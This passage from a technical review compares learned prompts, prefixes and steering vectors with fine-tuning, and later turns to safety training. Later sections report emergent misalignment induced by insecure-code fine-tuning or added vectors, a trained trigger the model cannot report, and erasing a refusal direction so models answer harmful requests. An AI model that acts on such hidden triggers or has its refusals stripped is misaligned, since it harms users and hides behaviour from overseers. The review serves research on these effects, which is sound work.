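−‖x‖²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

The first term is the same for every i and cancels out of the average. Each virtual token's attention score for input x must then equal the other two terms, and its value must equal yᵢ. For inputs with d numbers, these conditions amount to d + 2 linear equations in the entries of the virtual token. If the model is at least d + 2 wide and its weights are random, the equations have a solution with probability one.

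The input also attends to itself, which would distort the average. Hsu and Lai therefore add a constant β to the scores of all the virtual tokens. This pushes the prefix's share of the attention, λ, towards one, so the head's output is almost entirely an average of the prompt's values. The input affects the result only by determining which virtual tokens get the most attention.

The prompt needs one virtual token per known point. With n virtual tokens, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+D)), apart from logarithmic factors, where D is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary and α measures the function's smoothness, up to a maximum of 1. For α = 1, halving the error takes four times as many virtual tokens when D = 2 and 64 times as many when D = 10. The vectors must also get larger as the prompt gets longer. With random attention weights but fixed input and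 output maps, the bound on their length grows as n^(2/(2α+D)) divided by the square root of the model's width, plus a constant. Randomizing the input and output maps as well divides the first term by the width instead of its square root, but adds a term that grows with the square root of the width.

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a function defined on the surface of a sphere, using a model of width 256. The construction's error was almost identical to the ordinary estimator's. Training the prompt by gradient descent instead did slightly better than the construction in the version with fixed input and output maps. In the fully random version it learned nothing useful, even though the construction shows that good prompts exist for that model. Hsu and Lai attributed this failure to attention scores too large for gradient methods to handle.

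### What these proofs leave open about pretrained models

Wang and colleagues prove that there is a transformer for which every function in the class has a prompt. In practice, we need to know whether a particular pretrained transformer has a prompt for a particular function. A transformer built to treat its prompt as an index into a list of functions would satisfy the theorem, but it is no guide to pretrained models, because nothing in pretraining rewards a model for containing such a list.

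Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, make the same objection to earlier universality proofs. They also calculate the prompt length required by a construction that Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues published in 2025. With embeddings of 768 numbers, memorizing two input-output pairs of length two would take a prompt of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

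This objection doesn't apply to Hsu and Lai's result, which holds for almost any random weights, and a trained attention head could well satisfy the same condition. But their model has no other heads or layers to interfere, and it lacks the residual path, the feed-forward part and the masking of later positions. They leave open whether adding these would make prompts more or less powerful. The construction also uses the model for little more than looking up and averaging examples, and it uses none of the pretrained skills that are the main reason to prompt a language model.

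### Two examples that no prompt can fit

For a single layer that meets certain conditions, Wang and colleagues also constructed a dataset of two examples and proved that no prompt, however long, can make the layer reproduce it.

Both examples end in the same token, and the output must be right at that token. Its query is the same in both, so it divides its attention among the prompt's positions in the same proportions and gets the same average v from them. Only the prompt's total share of attention, λ, can differ between the examples. A prompt can only move the attention output from its old value t towards v, so the output can reach the required value g only if v lies beyond g on the straight line from t through g. Each example restricts v to one such half-line, and v must lie on both. Suppose the first example requires a move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the second from (0, 1) to (0, 2). Then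 v must lie on the horizontal axis to the right of 1 and also on the vertical axis above 2, which is impossible. A longer prompt can produce v in more ways, but v is still the same for both examples.

The conditions mostly ensure that the feed-forward part cannot turn a wrong attention output into the right answer, but fine-tuning can change the feed-forward part itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ten-dimensional tokens, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, while either fine-tuning the feed-forward part or using rank-two LoRA brought the error almost to zero. Meyer and colleagues extend the impossibility result to layers with several heads, provided the layer is wide enough relative to the number of heads.

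In another theorem, Wang and colleagues construct, for any single layer of width d, a dataset of n examples (n < d) that takes at least n virtual tokens to memorize. LoRA can memorize n examples with a number of parameters proportional to nd. Since n virtual tokens also contain nd numbers, the theorem leaves open whether prompts need more parameters than LoRA.

Their result for deeper models depends on a strong condition. In every layer, what the attention part adds to two different inputs must differ by less than the inputs themselves do, and the same must hold for the feed-forward part. The additions then can't cancel the original difference, so no prompt can make two different inputs give exactly the same output. Getting a language model to predict the same token for both inputs is much easier, because that token only has to be the most probable one in each case. The condition also requires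 the prompt's vectors to be small. When Wang and colleagues trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, its vectors kept growing until the training loss leveled off.

### A limit proportional to prompt length

Meyer and colleagues prove their main bound, which applies to transformers of any depth and with any weights, by comparing two counts. Suppose a prompt of p virtual tokens must produce k chosen outputs for k given inputs, each m tokens long. Let r be the largest allowed vector size, ε the permitted error, and L the most the model can magnify a small change in its input.

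Two prompts that differ by less than ε/L give outputs that differ by less than ε, so they are interchangeable. This leaves at most (3Lr/ε)ᵈᵖ prompts that matter, where d is the width of the model. The number of clearly different ways to choose the k outputs is at least (r/3ε)ᵈᵐᵏ. Once the second number exceeds the first, some choices are out of reach of every prompt. This happens when

k > (p/m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

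The number of pairs a prompt can reliably memorize therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of a pair.

If r = 300ε and L = 1,000, the ratio of logarithms is about 2.98. With 20 virtual tokens and pairs of length five, the right-hand side is 11.9, so the guarantee fails from 12 pairs on. The failure is abrupt, since a prompt in a model of width 4,096 can reach fewer than one in 10³⁷⁰⁰ of the possible sets of 12 outputs. Doubling the prompt to 40 virtual tokens moves the threshold to 24 pairs.

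Twelve pairs is far below what the text-storage experiments suggest, because the theorem requires every number in every output vector to be correct to within the allowed error. At this precision, specifying one output vector takes about 27,000 bits, whereas choosing a token takes 15. For text, the simple bit count is more informative. Twenty virtual tokens have 1.3 million bits, and an arbitrary five-token answer takes 75, so the prompt can store at most about 17,500 unrelated answers. The real number is probably much smaller, because Llama 3.1 8B used only about 7% of a vector's capacity. L is also uncertain and could be far larger in a deep model, which would loosen Meyer and colleagues' bound.

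Meyer and colleagues prove a second limit that holds however long the prompt is. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends roughly on which vectors it contains and in what proportions. If the vectors have limited size, only a finite number of these mixtures differ enough to matter. The limit is roughly (2Lr)ᵈ pairs, which for L = 1,000, r = 1 and d = 4,096 is a number with more than 13,000 digits. Real models do worse with long prompts well before that point. The limit is therefore much too high to explain the problem, though Meyer and colleagues present it as the first formal explanation.

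### How both kinds of result can be true

Hsu and Lai prove that a single layer can approximate almost any function when the position that produces the answer holds the input itself, because different inputs then attend to different virtual tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot fit their two examples, which have the same token in that position, so the prompt can't distinguish them. Deeper models can avoid this problem because, by the second layer, that position has already gathered information from the rest of the text.

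The bounds on memory are also consistent with the constructions. Hsu and Lai use one virtual token per known point, so the number of points grows in proportion to prompt length. Their vectors grow without limit as the prompt gets longer, so the cap for prompts of any length does not apply, because it assumes vectors of limited size. Wang and colleagues choose their transformer after setting the error tolerance, and can make it as sensitive to its prompt as the proof requires. Meyer and colleagues' bounds get looser as that sensitivity, L, increases.

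The more of a fine-tuned behavior the original model can already produce, the less restrictive the limits are. If fine-tuning taught 100,000 unrelated facts, and each took 100 bits to specify, a prompt would have to carry 10 million bits. That would take 153 virtual tokens if the model could use each vector's full capacity, and about 2,050 at the rate Kuratov and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. An instruction to answer in French takes only a few tokens and affects every answer, because the model already knows French. Refusing harmful requests could also take only a few tokens to specify if the original model already distinguishes them from harmless ones.

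## How closely learned prompts match fine-tuning in experiments

A learned prompt is hard to judge when the best possible result is unknown. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, avoided this problem by training small models to predict coin flips, for which probability theory gives the best predictions exactly. They also had a theory of when a prompt should be able to match fine-tuning.

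### A prompt as evidence

Suppose a model trains on many sequences from many different sources, and nothing labels the source. Let τ stand for the source. The predictor with the lowest average error is then a Bayesian one. It starts with a prior, which is how often each source occurs in training, updates the probabilities of the sources after every token, and predicts

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, τ) p(τ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) dτ

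Because training reduces prediction error, it pushes a network towards this formula. A prompt then works like extra observations, changing the probabilities of the sources but not each source's predictions.

If the target is a single source that occurred in pretraining, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can make the model almost optimal, because a long sample from that source drives the source's probability towards one. Genewein and colleagues predict problems with two other kinds of target. One is a mixture of several sources, because more evidence usually concentrates the probability on a single source. The other is a source unlike anything in pretraining, because its prior probability is zero and no evidence can raise it. A model trained on coins across the full range of biases can already predict a coin whose exact bias never came up, so that coin would not count as new in this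 sense.

### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues pretrained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n flips with k heads, the best prediction gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads. The team then adapted each model to a new target using sequences of 50 flips and tested it on sequences of 200.

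The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, so the right prediction is 20% whatever the earlier flips were. A prompt of three tails gets the pretrained predictor to exactly 20%, but if the next flip is heads, the prediction jumps to about 33%. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails works much better, since one more head only moves the prediction from 20.6% to 21.4%. Short hard prompts therefore can't keep the prediction close to 20%. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 hard prompts of six flips, and none was optimal.

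A soft prompt of six vectors was optimal in both networks and stayed close to optimal for all 200 coin flips, four times the length used in training. In the pretrained networks, one main direction of the internal state tracks the number of flips so far, and another tracks the ratio of heads to tails. The soft prompt can push the state to places that no sequence of six flips could reach. Most of the methods that changed weights also did very well on this target.

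The second target was an even mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%, with each sequence generated by one of them. The best predictor's probability of heads starts at 50%, rises to 68% after one head, and levels off at 80% if the heads continue. The pretrained predictor would reach 92% after ten heads in a row, because its prior includes coins that nearly always land heads. Prompting it with three heads and three tails makes those coins less likely, but it also makes a fair coin more likely, so the prediction after one further head is only 56%. Starting from a uniform prior, any sequence of flips produces a distribution over the coin's chance of heads with a single peak, while the target distribution has two.

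No learned prompt reached the optimum on the mixture. The soft prompt improved on the untuned model, but lengthening it from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks. Rank-4 LoRA, which Genewein and colleagues used only in the transformer, reached it there too. The theory covers only prompts made of real tokens, but its prediction also held for free vectors.

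Both targets in the coin experiments use coins from within the pretraining range, so the experiments don't test the prediction about new tasks. Genewein and colleagues instead cite Petrov and colleagues' results on toy models for that prediction, where prefixes mostly selected skills the model already had.

Genewein and colleagues froze a transformer with random weights and trained only a soft prompt. The prompted network came close to optimal on the two-coin mixture and on the original task of predicting a coin of unknown bias. LoRA did better, and the soft prompt's predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips. A random network has no learned prior for a prompt to update, so soft prompts must be able to do more than supply evidence. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. These results fit Hsu and Lai's result on prompting attention with random weights.

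The limit on mixtures also has exceptions. If pretraining had used only two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possible. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor, which they call artificial, that treats its prompt as a program for computing a new prior and can produce any mixture in a given class. Language models that follow written instructions may be somewhat closer to this predictor than coin predictors are, in which case the limit would restrict them less.

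### Comparisons on language tasks

Lester and colleagues found in 2021 that soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in small language models but caught up as models grew to billions of weights. Wang and colleagues note in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefix tuning matched more complex methods in several early benchmarks. According to *Dual LoRA* (2025), P-Tuning v2, another method from 2021, closed the gap to full fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks across a wide range of model sizes.

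Recent comparisons look much worse for learned prompts. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 27 datasets with seven methods. The soft prompts had 100 virtual tokens, the prefixes had 32 positions, and LoRA had rank 16. P-Tuning is a soft prompt that a small auxiliary network generates during training. Averaging the published scores by type of task, on scales from 0 to 100, gives:

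| Task type | Datasets | Original model | Soft prompt | P-Tuning | Prefix | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 15 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 87.3 |
| Knowledge and common sense | 6 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 59.3 | 32.5 | 84.0 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 68.8 |
| Writing code | 3 | 28.5 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 17.3 | 28.2 |

The paper's overall averages differ slightly from what these scores imply but show the same gap, with 80.1 for LoRA, 51.7 for P-Tuning, 50.0 for soft prompts and 45.9 for prefixes.

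In most rows, the learned prompts did worse than the original model with no further training. The training must have failed, rather than reached a limit on what the vectors can do, because a soft prompt made of a few harmless words would have left the scores roughly unchanged. On one dataset, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the original model scored 0.5, the soft prompt 0.7 and LoRA 88.2. The original model was probably not answering in the required form, and the soft prompt did not fix this. Belanec and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method. They report that models with learned prompts sometimes ended up predicting only one class, and they think better results would probably require tuning the settings for each dataset.

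Another comparison on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, supports this reading. In *PEFT-Bench*, the prefix scored 24.9, about what guessing among four options would give, while LoRA scored 94.8. In the survey *PEFT A2Z* (2025), a prefix for Llama 2 13B scored 80.0, while AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, scored 91.6. The models and training differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of about 12 points is more believable than one of 70.

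In *Program-as-Weights*, a prefix did about six points worse than a LoRA update even when the two were the same size.

Having little data doesn't consistently favor learned prompts or fine-tuning. Among the datasets that Belanec and colleagues list as low-resource, the prefix scored 85.7 and LoRA 88.0 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but the prefix scored 7.5 and LoRA 97.8 on COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event. Prefixes also did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests with one example per class. *Empirical Analysis of the Strengths and Weaknesses of PEFT Techniques for LLMs*, which tested the FLAN-T5 model, found that methods that train few parameters converge more slowly than full fine-tuning when data are scarce, contrary to a common belief.

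On tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning can make the model worse. LoRA lowered Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 79.2 to 69.1, while the soft prompt lowered it only to 73.6. On the code datasets, LoRA was no better on average than the original model. A soft prompt can therefore come close to LoRA, or beat it, simply because there was nothing useful to learn from the training examples.

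These benchmarks don't settle whether Lester and colleagues' finding about scale still holds. *PEFT-Bench*, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* and *PEFT A2Z* all stop at 13 billion parameters, far below the largest current models. *PEFT-Bench* also has no results for full fine-tuning, so LoRA has to stand in for it. This is often reasonable. In a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for example, LoRA's reward curve matched that of full fine-tuning. But in *Look Within or Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show that methods like LoRA can reach only a strict subset of the solutions that full fine-tuning can, and they doubt that these methods do as well on complex tasks.

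### Storing a document in trained keys and values

Learned prefixes do much better at teaching a model the contents of a document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid storing keys and values in memory for every token of a long document. They replaced the cache with an ordinary prefix, a much shorter set of trained keys and values that they call a cartridge.

Their first attempt trained the prefix to predict the document's own text. The prefix memorized the text almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model could then do little except recite it. It did badly on questions that required reasoning about the document or combining parts of it. In the experiments on storing text in one vector, too, the model could reproduce a text without being able to use it.

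The version that worked changed both the training data and the training objective. Eyuboglu and colleagues split the document into chunks, put each chunk in the model's context, and had the model ask and answer its own questions about it. They then trained the prefix so that the model without the chunk would give the same next-token probabilities as it had with the chunk. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the target was the same model with text in its context, not a fine-tuned model.

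Across their benchmarks, the trained prefixes matched the quality of having the document in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. One test was translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a 484,000-token textbook. The model, Llama 8B, has a context window of only 128,000 tokens. A prefix trained on the whole textbook beat the model with the first 130,000 tokens in context by 11 points on chrF, which scores a translation by how many short character sequences it shares with a reference. The prefix also matched the model's performance with a 60,000-token version of the textbook that the benchmark's creators had cut by hand to the relevant parts.

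This is hard to reconcile with the idea that prefixes can only select what a model already has. The model presumably had very little information about Kalamang beforehand. But it could already use a grammar and a word list placed in its context, and the prefix supplies those in compressed form. In the Bayesian account, the model has learned how to learn from documents, and the prefix gives it evidence about an unfamiliar subject. These experiments don't show that a prefix can teach a model something it could not have learned from text in its context.

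Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA updates on the same material. At about 0.6 gigabytes each, the prefix beat LoRA by 4.5 chrF points on the Kalamang test. The difference was larger on unrelated questions. As the LoRA update grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. As the prefix grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes, accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%.

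The theorem by Gupta and colleagues, which compares prefix length with the rank of a LoRA update, offers one possible explanation for the prefix's advantage. When both use the same amount of memory, the number of prefix positions is much larger than the LoRA rank. In Llama 3 8B, for example, each unit of rank on the query and value matrices uses as many parameters as 6.5 prefix positions. The prefixes in *Cartridges* had up to 8,192 positions, compared with 32 in *PEFT-Bench*.

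A prefix's accuracy also depends heavily on its starting values. On LongHealth, a set of questions about patient records, prefixes reached 29.9% accuracy when they started from random vectors, 51.3% when they started from the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% when they started from the opening tokens of the document. A poor start can lower accuracy by about 25 points, which is another reason to distrust benchmarks that train every method with default settings. However, good training takes a lot of compute, about half an hour on eight H100 processors for a Llama 8B prefix that matches the full document. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) applies the same training objective to large collections of documents, again without changing the model's weights.

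All of these are prefixes, so the results don't necessarily carry over to soft prompts, which are more limited.

### Behaviors that amount to one added vector

When a one-position prefix takes a small and roughly constant share of the attention, its effect is close to adding one fixed vector at every position. So if a fine-tuned behavior consists of adding a fixed vector, a prefix should reproduce it well. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that several fine-tuned behaviors do consist of adding a fixed vector.

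The experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and training sets whose effects go beyond what the examples state. One set trains the model to choose the riskier of two options without ever describing the choices as risky, and the model afterwards describes itself as risk-seeking. Another gives the distances between real cities and a place called something like "City 12345", and the model can then name that city. A third shows inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, which the model can then describe.

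Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA update on a single layer and recorded what it added to that layer's output at 40 positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the added vectors lay along a single direction, although a rank-64 update could have added very different vectors at each position. For the model trained to be cautious, this direction made words such as "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce" more likely.

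A single vector trained directly, with the model's weights frozen, matched or outperformed LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks at bringing out knowledge or self-description that the examples only implied. Risk-seeking is a simple personality trait, and one vector was enough to recreate it, including the way the model described itself.

How closely this resembles a learned prompt depends on where the vector is added. For the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added it only at the tokens of the code name. Their best layer for one of the functions was layer 2, close to the input, so the vector acted much like a learned embedding for the code name. For the risk task, they added it at the last position before the answer, and single-layer training worked best around layer 22. An input vector could affect that point only indirectly, through everything the model computes in between.

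One added vector can also produce behavior that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. With a single vector always added at the last position, the model got nearly all unseen examples right. The vector seems to work by changing the query at that position so that it picks up the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original queries in all the layers above, the effect disappeared. But the model couldn't report that it had a trigger, and neither could the model trained with LoRA.

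In mathematical reasoning, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning did not match training the full model, and suggests this is because every token gets the same vector. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), however, a rank-one LoRA update to a 32-billion-parameter model recovered 73 to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Such an update is only slightly more flexible than a constant vector, because it adds a single direction to each matrix's output, but by an amount that depends on the token. Adding the same directions by a fixed amount had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the usual size of the activations, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

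### The misbehavior that follows training on insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. It is a good test for learned inputs because the narrow fine-tuning has broad effects.

Jacob Dunefsky showed that emergent misalignment can occur without changing a model's weights. In the post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, he describes optimizing a vector on one training example, without using a fine-tuned model, to make a model write a piece of harmful code. Adding that vector also made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

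Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, instead extracted their vectors from a fine-tuned model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with LoRA on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same 6,000 coding requests, without answers, and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at each layer. Adding these averages to the original model had the following effect on two sets of harmful requests that played no part in the training. The numbers are the share of requests that got an answer both harmful and coherent:

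| Model | StrongREJECT, 313 requests | HEx-PHI, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original with added vectors | 23.3% | 35.3% |

The rates are close, but they are weaker evidence that the behavior was recreated than they appear. Cao and colleagues could choose how strongly to add the vectors. Harmful answers stayed rare below a certain strength and then increased quickly, so the similarity depends partly on the strength chosen. These tests also use openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model stops refusing, whereas Betley and colleagues discovered harmful answers to innocent questions. The answers also differed. On a score that Cao and colleagues interpret as better when lower, the fine-tuned model got 69.4 on StrongREJECT and the model with added vectors got 10.3. They describe the second model's answers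 as more readable and more relevant to the request, which would make them more useful to someone with bad intentions.

In the post *emergent misalignment on a budget*, a LoRA update to a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was enough to cause emergent misalignment. A vector extracted from that update reproduced the effect only partly, too little to suggest that one vector at one layer accounts for it. Cao and colleagues had more success with a separate vector for each layer, which may explain some of the difference.

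*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a possible explanation for why such a broad behavior is so easy to trigger. It gives evidence that becoming generally harmful is a more stable and efficient solution to the training task than being harmful only within it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning moves a model's internal vectors in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated ones. They could also use the original model's internal vectors to predict how well-behaved the fine-tuned model's answers would be. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, the pretrained model has probably already learned to predict malicious writers, and fine-tuning makes it treat the text as coming from one. If so, a prompt should be able to have the same effect.

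*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, so not every model has this behavior to recreate. Stopping the fine-tuning early prevented it in most cases. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately in 8 models and 13 training sets. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so a single rate does not identify the behavior.

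The experiments by Dunefsky and by Cao and colleagues, like the single-layer experiment, added vectors inside the model, so none of them shows that a soft prompt would work. To test this, one could train virtual tokens on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code and compare the result with the LoRA model on each of Domingues and colleagues' eight measures.

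## Recreating safety training with a learned prompt

Wang, Engels and colleagues recreated a preference for risky options with a single vector. Refusal of harmful requests also depends largely on one direction in a chat model's activations, and most of the change that safety training makes appears in the first few words of the response. Both findings suggest that a learned prompt could reproduce much of the effect of safety training.

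### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its internal vectors at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

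r = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests)

This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the direction throughout the model made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before. Arditi and colleagues don't claim to know what r represents. It could be closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal.

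Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, spanning several dimensions, that can all control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that an attack can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

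*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing for safety and refusing because a request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core that all the directions share, and says the remaining differences affect the style of the refusal. So one vector may be enough to make a model refuse, but not to reproduce how a particular safety-trained model refuses.

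### The first few tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, and at each position they checked how the original model ranked the token the chat model chose. That token was the original model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words that set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". They were largest near the start of the answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the original model's top five.

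These figures make the two models look more alike than they are, because the original model was always given the chat model's preceding words. Once a response begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", almost any language model will predict the rest of a refusal. The original model might never have started a refusal on its own. This setup, called teacher forcing, hid the same kind of problem in the experiments on storing text in a vector.

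*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) studied original and chat versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that the usual safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with a staged curriculum, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training.

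A model can also keep recognizing harm after the point where it would normally refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of responses. The model's internal vectors at those tokens separated harmful responses from harmless ones, more clearly when the tokens were inserted later in the response. The vectors at the response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

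### Why a prefix could supply this change

A one-position prefix can act much like a fixed added vector, and the attention algebra allows that vector to point along r. The prefix also would not need to keep its influence through a long answer, because the first few tokens of the answer largely determine whether the model refuses. At that stage, the prefix competes for attention only with the request.

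Making the model refuse only harmful requests is harder, but a model that refuses everything is useless. A fixed shift can do this only if the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along r exceeds 8, and that a harmful request brings it to 6 and a harmless one to 2. A prefix that adds 3 makes the model refuse only the harmful request, while one that adds 7 makes it refuse both. If both requests brought the activation to 4, no fixed shift could separate them.

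Arditi and colleagues studied only models that had already learned to refuse. In the original model, before safety training, recognizing harm might not be connected to refusing, so a prompt would have to supply that connection too. Experiments are needed to find out whether a prompt can do this.

### Examples that make an original model refuse

Lin and colleagues tested this with ordinary text. Their prompt, URIAL, combines a description of how an assistant should behave with a few sample questions and answers. The standard version has three samples and 1,011 tokens. In one sample, the user asks about hurting someone, and the assistant declines, explains why and suggests something better.

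ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful or provocative requests for safety, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Original, no examples | Original, 3 examples | Original, 8 examples | Fine-tuned chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | not given | 5.00 |

Examples alone did little. Llama 2 7B scored only 1.97 with plain question-and-answer pairs, and 2.17 with pairs chosen from a large collection for their similarity to the request. URIAL probably worked better because it described and demonstrated cautious behavior. Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 with just the written description and one sample answer, about renewable energy, so it did not need the demonstration. This is strong evidence that the original model could already recognize such requests and decline them.

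These averages could still include many unsafe answers. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.29 would mean that about 18% of the answers were unsafe, while 4.97 would mean fewer than 1%. Going from three examples to eight slightly lowered Llama 2 7B's helpfulness score, from 4.22 to 4.08, which is about the same as the chat model's 4.10. None of the scores measures resistance to optimized attacks.

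*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the original models prompted with URIAL came fairly close to their official fine-tuned versions, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues had already tested, matched them. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn, and the paper suggests this is because URIAL contains no examples of longer conversations. MT-Bench measures instruction following, so these results don't show that refusal also weakens on the second turn. But a safety prompt has to work throughout a conversation, and Lin and colleagues' only evidence that URIAL does is a case study.

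Some safety training has been an attempt to copy a prompt into the weights. Lin and colleagues note that, as one step in a longer process, Bai and colleagues (2022) wrote a prompt of about 7,000 tokens with 14 examples and trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there. A prompt can reproduce that step because the model was trained to imitate the effect of one.

### Safety prompts trained as vectors

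In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how written safety prompts work before trying to improve them. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs of similar questions, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. After filtering out unsuitable questions, they kept 100 of each kind. They gave these to eight chat models with 7 billion weights each and examined the internal vector at the last input token.

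The models already separated harmful and harmless questions without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompt moved both kinds of question in a direction that made refusal more likely, which is the fixed shift from the numerical example. As expected, this increased refusals of harmless questions too. With Llama 2's standard safety prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 19% of a separate set of harmless questions, up from 1%. The model had already refused nearly all the harmful requests without the prompt, so there was almost no room for improvement.

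Zheng and colleagues then turned the written prompt into a soft prompt and trained its vectors in two ways, with the same 200 questions. The first was ordinary soft-prompt training, which makes chosen responses more probable. The second, which they call DRO, pushes the internal vector at the last input token towards refusal if the question is harmful and away from refusal if it is harmless, without using the wording of the response. A penalty keeps the rest of that vector close to what it was, so the model does not lose other information about the question.

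The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with, averaged over all eight:

| Test | No prompt | Written prompt | Ordinary soft prompt | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct, 100 requests | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| AdvBench, 100 requests | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| AdvBench with adversarial suffixes | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

DRO also reduced refusals of harmless questions, from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 62.5% with the written prompt, 63.5% with DRO and 56.3% with the ordinary soft prompt. Without its extra penalty, DRO's win rate fell to 52.6%.

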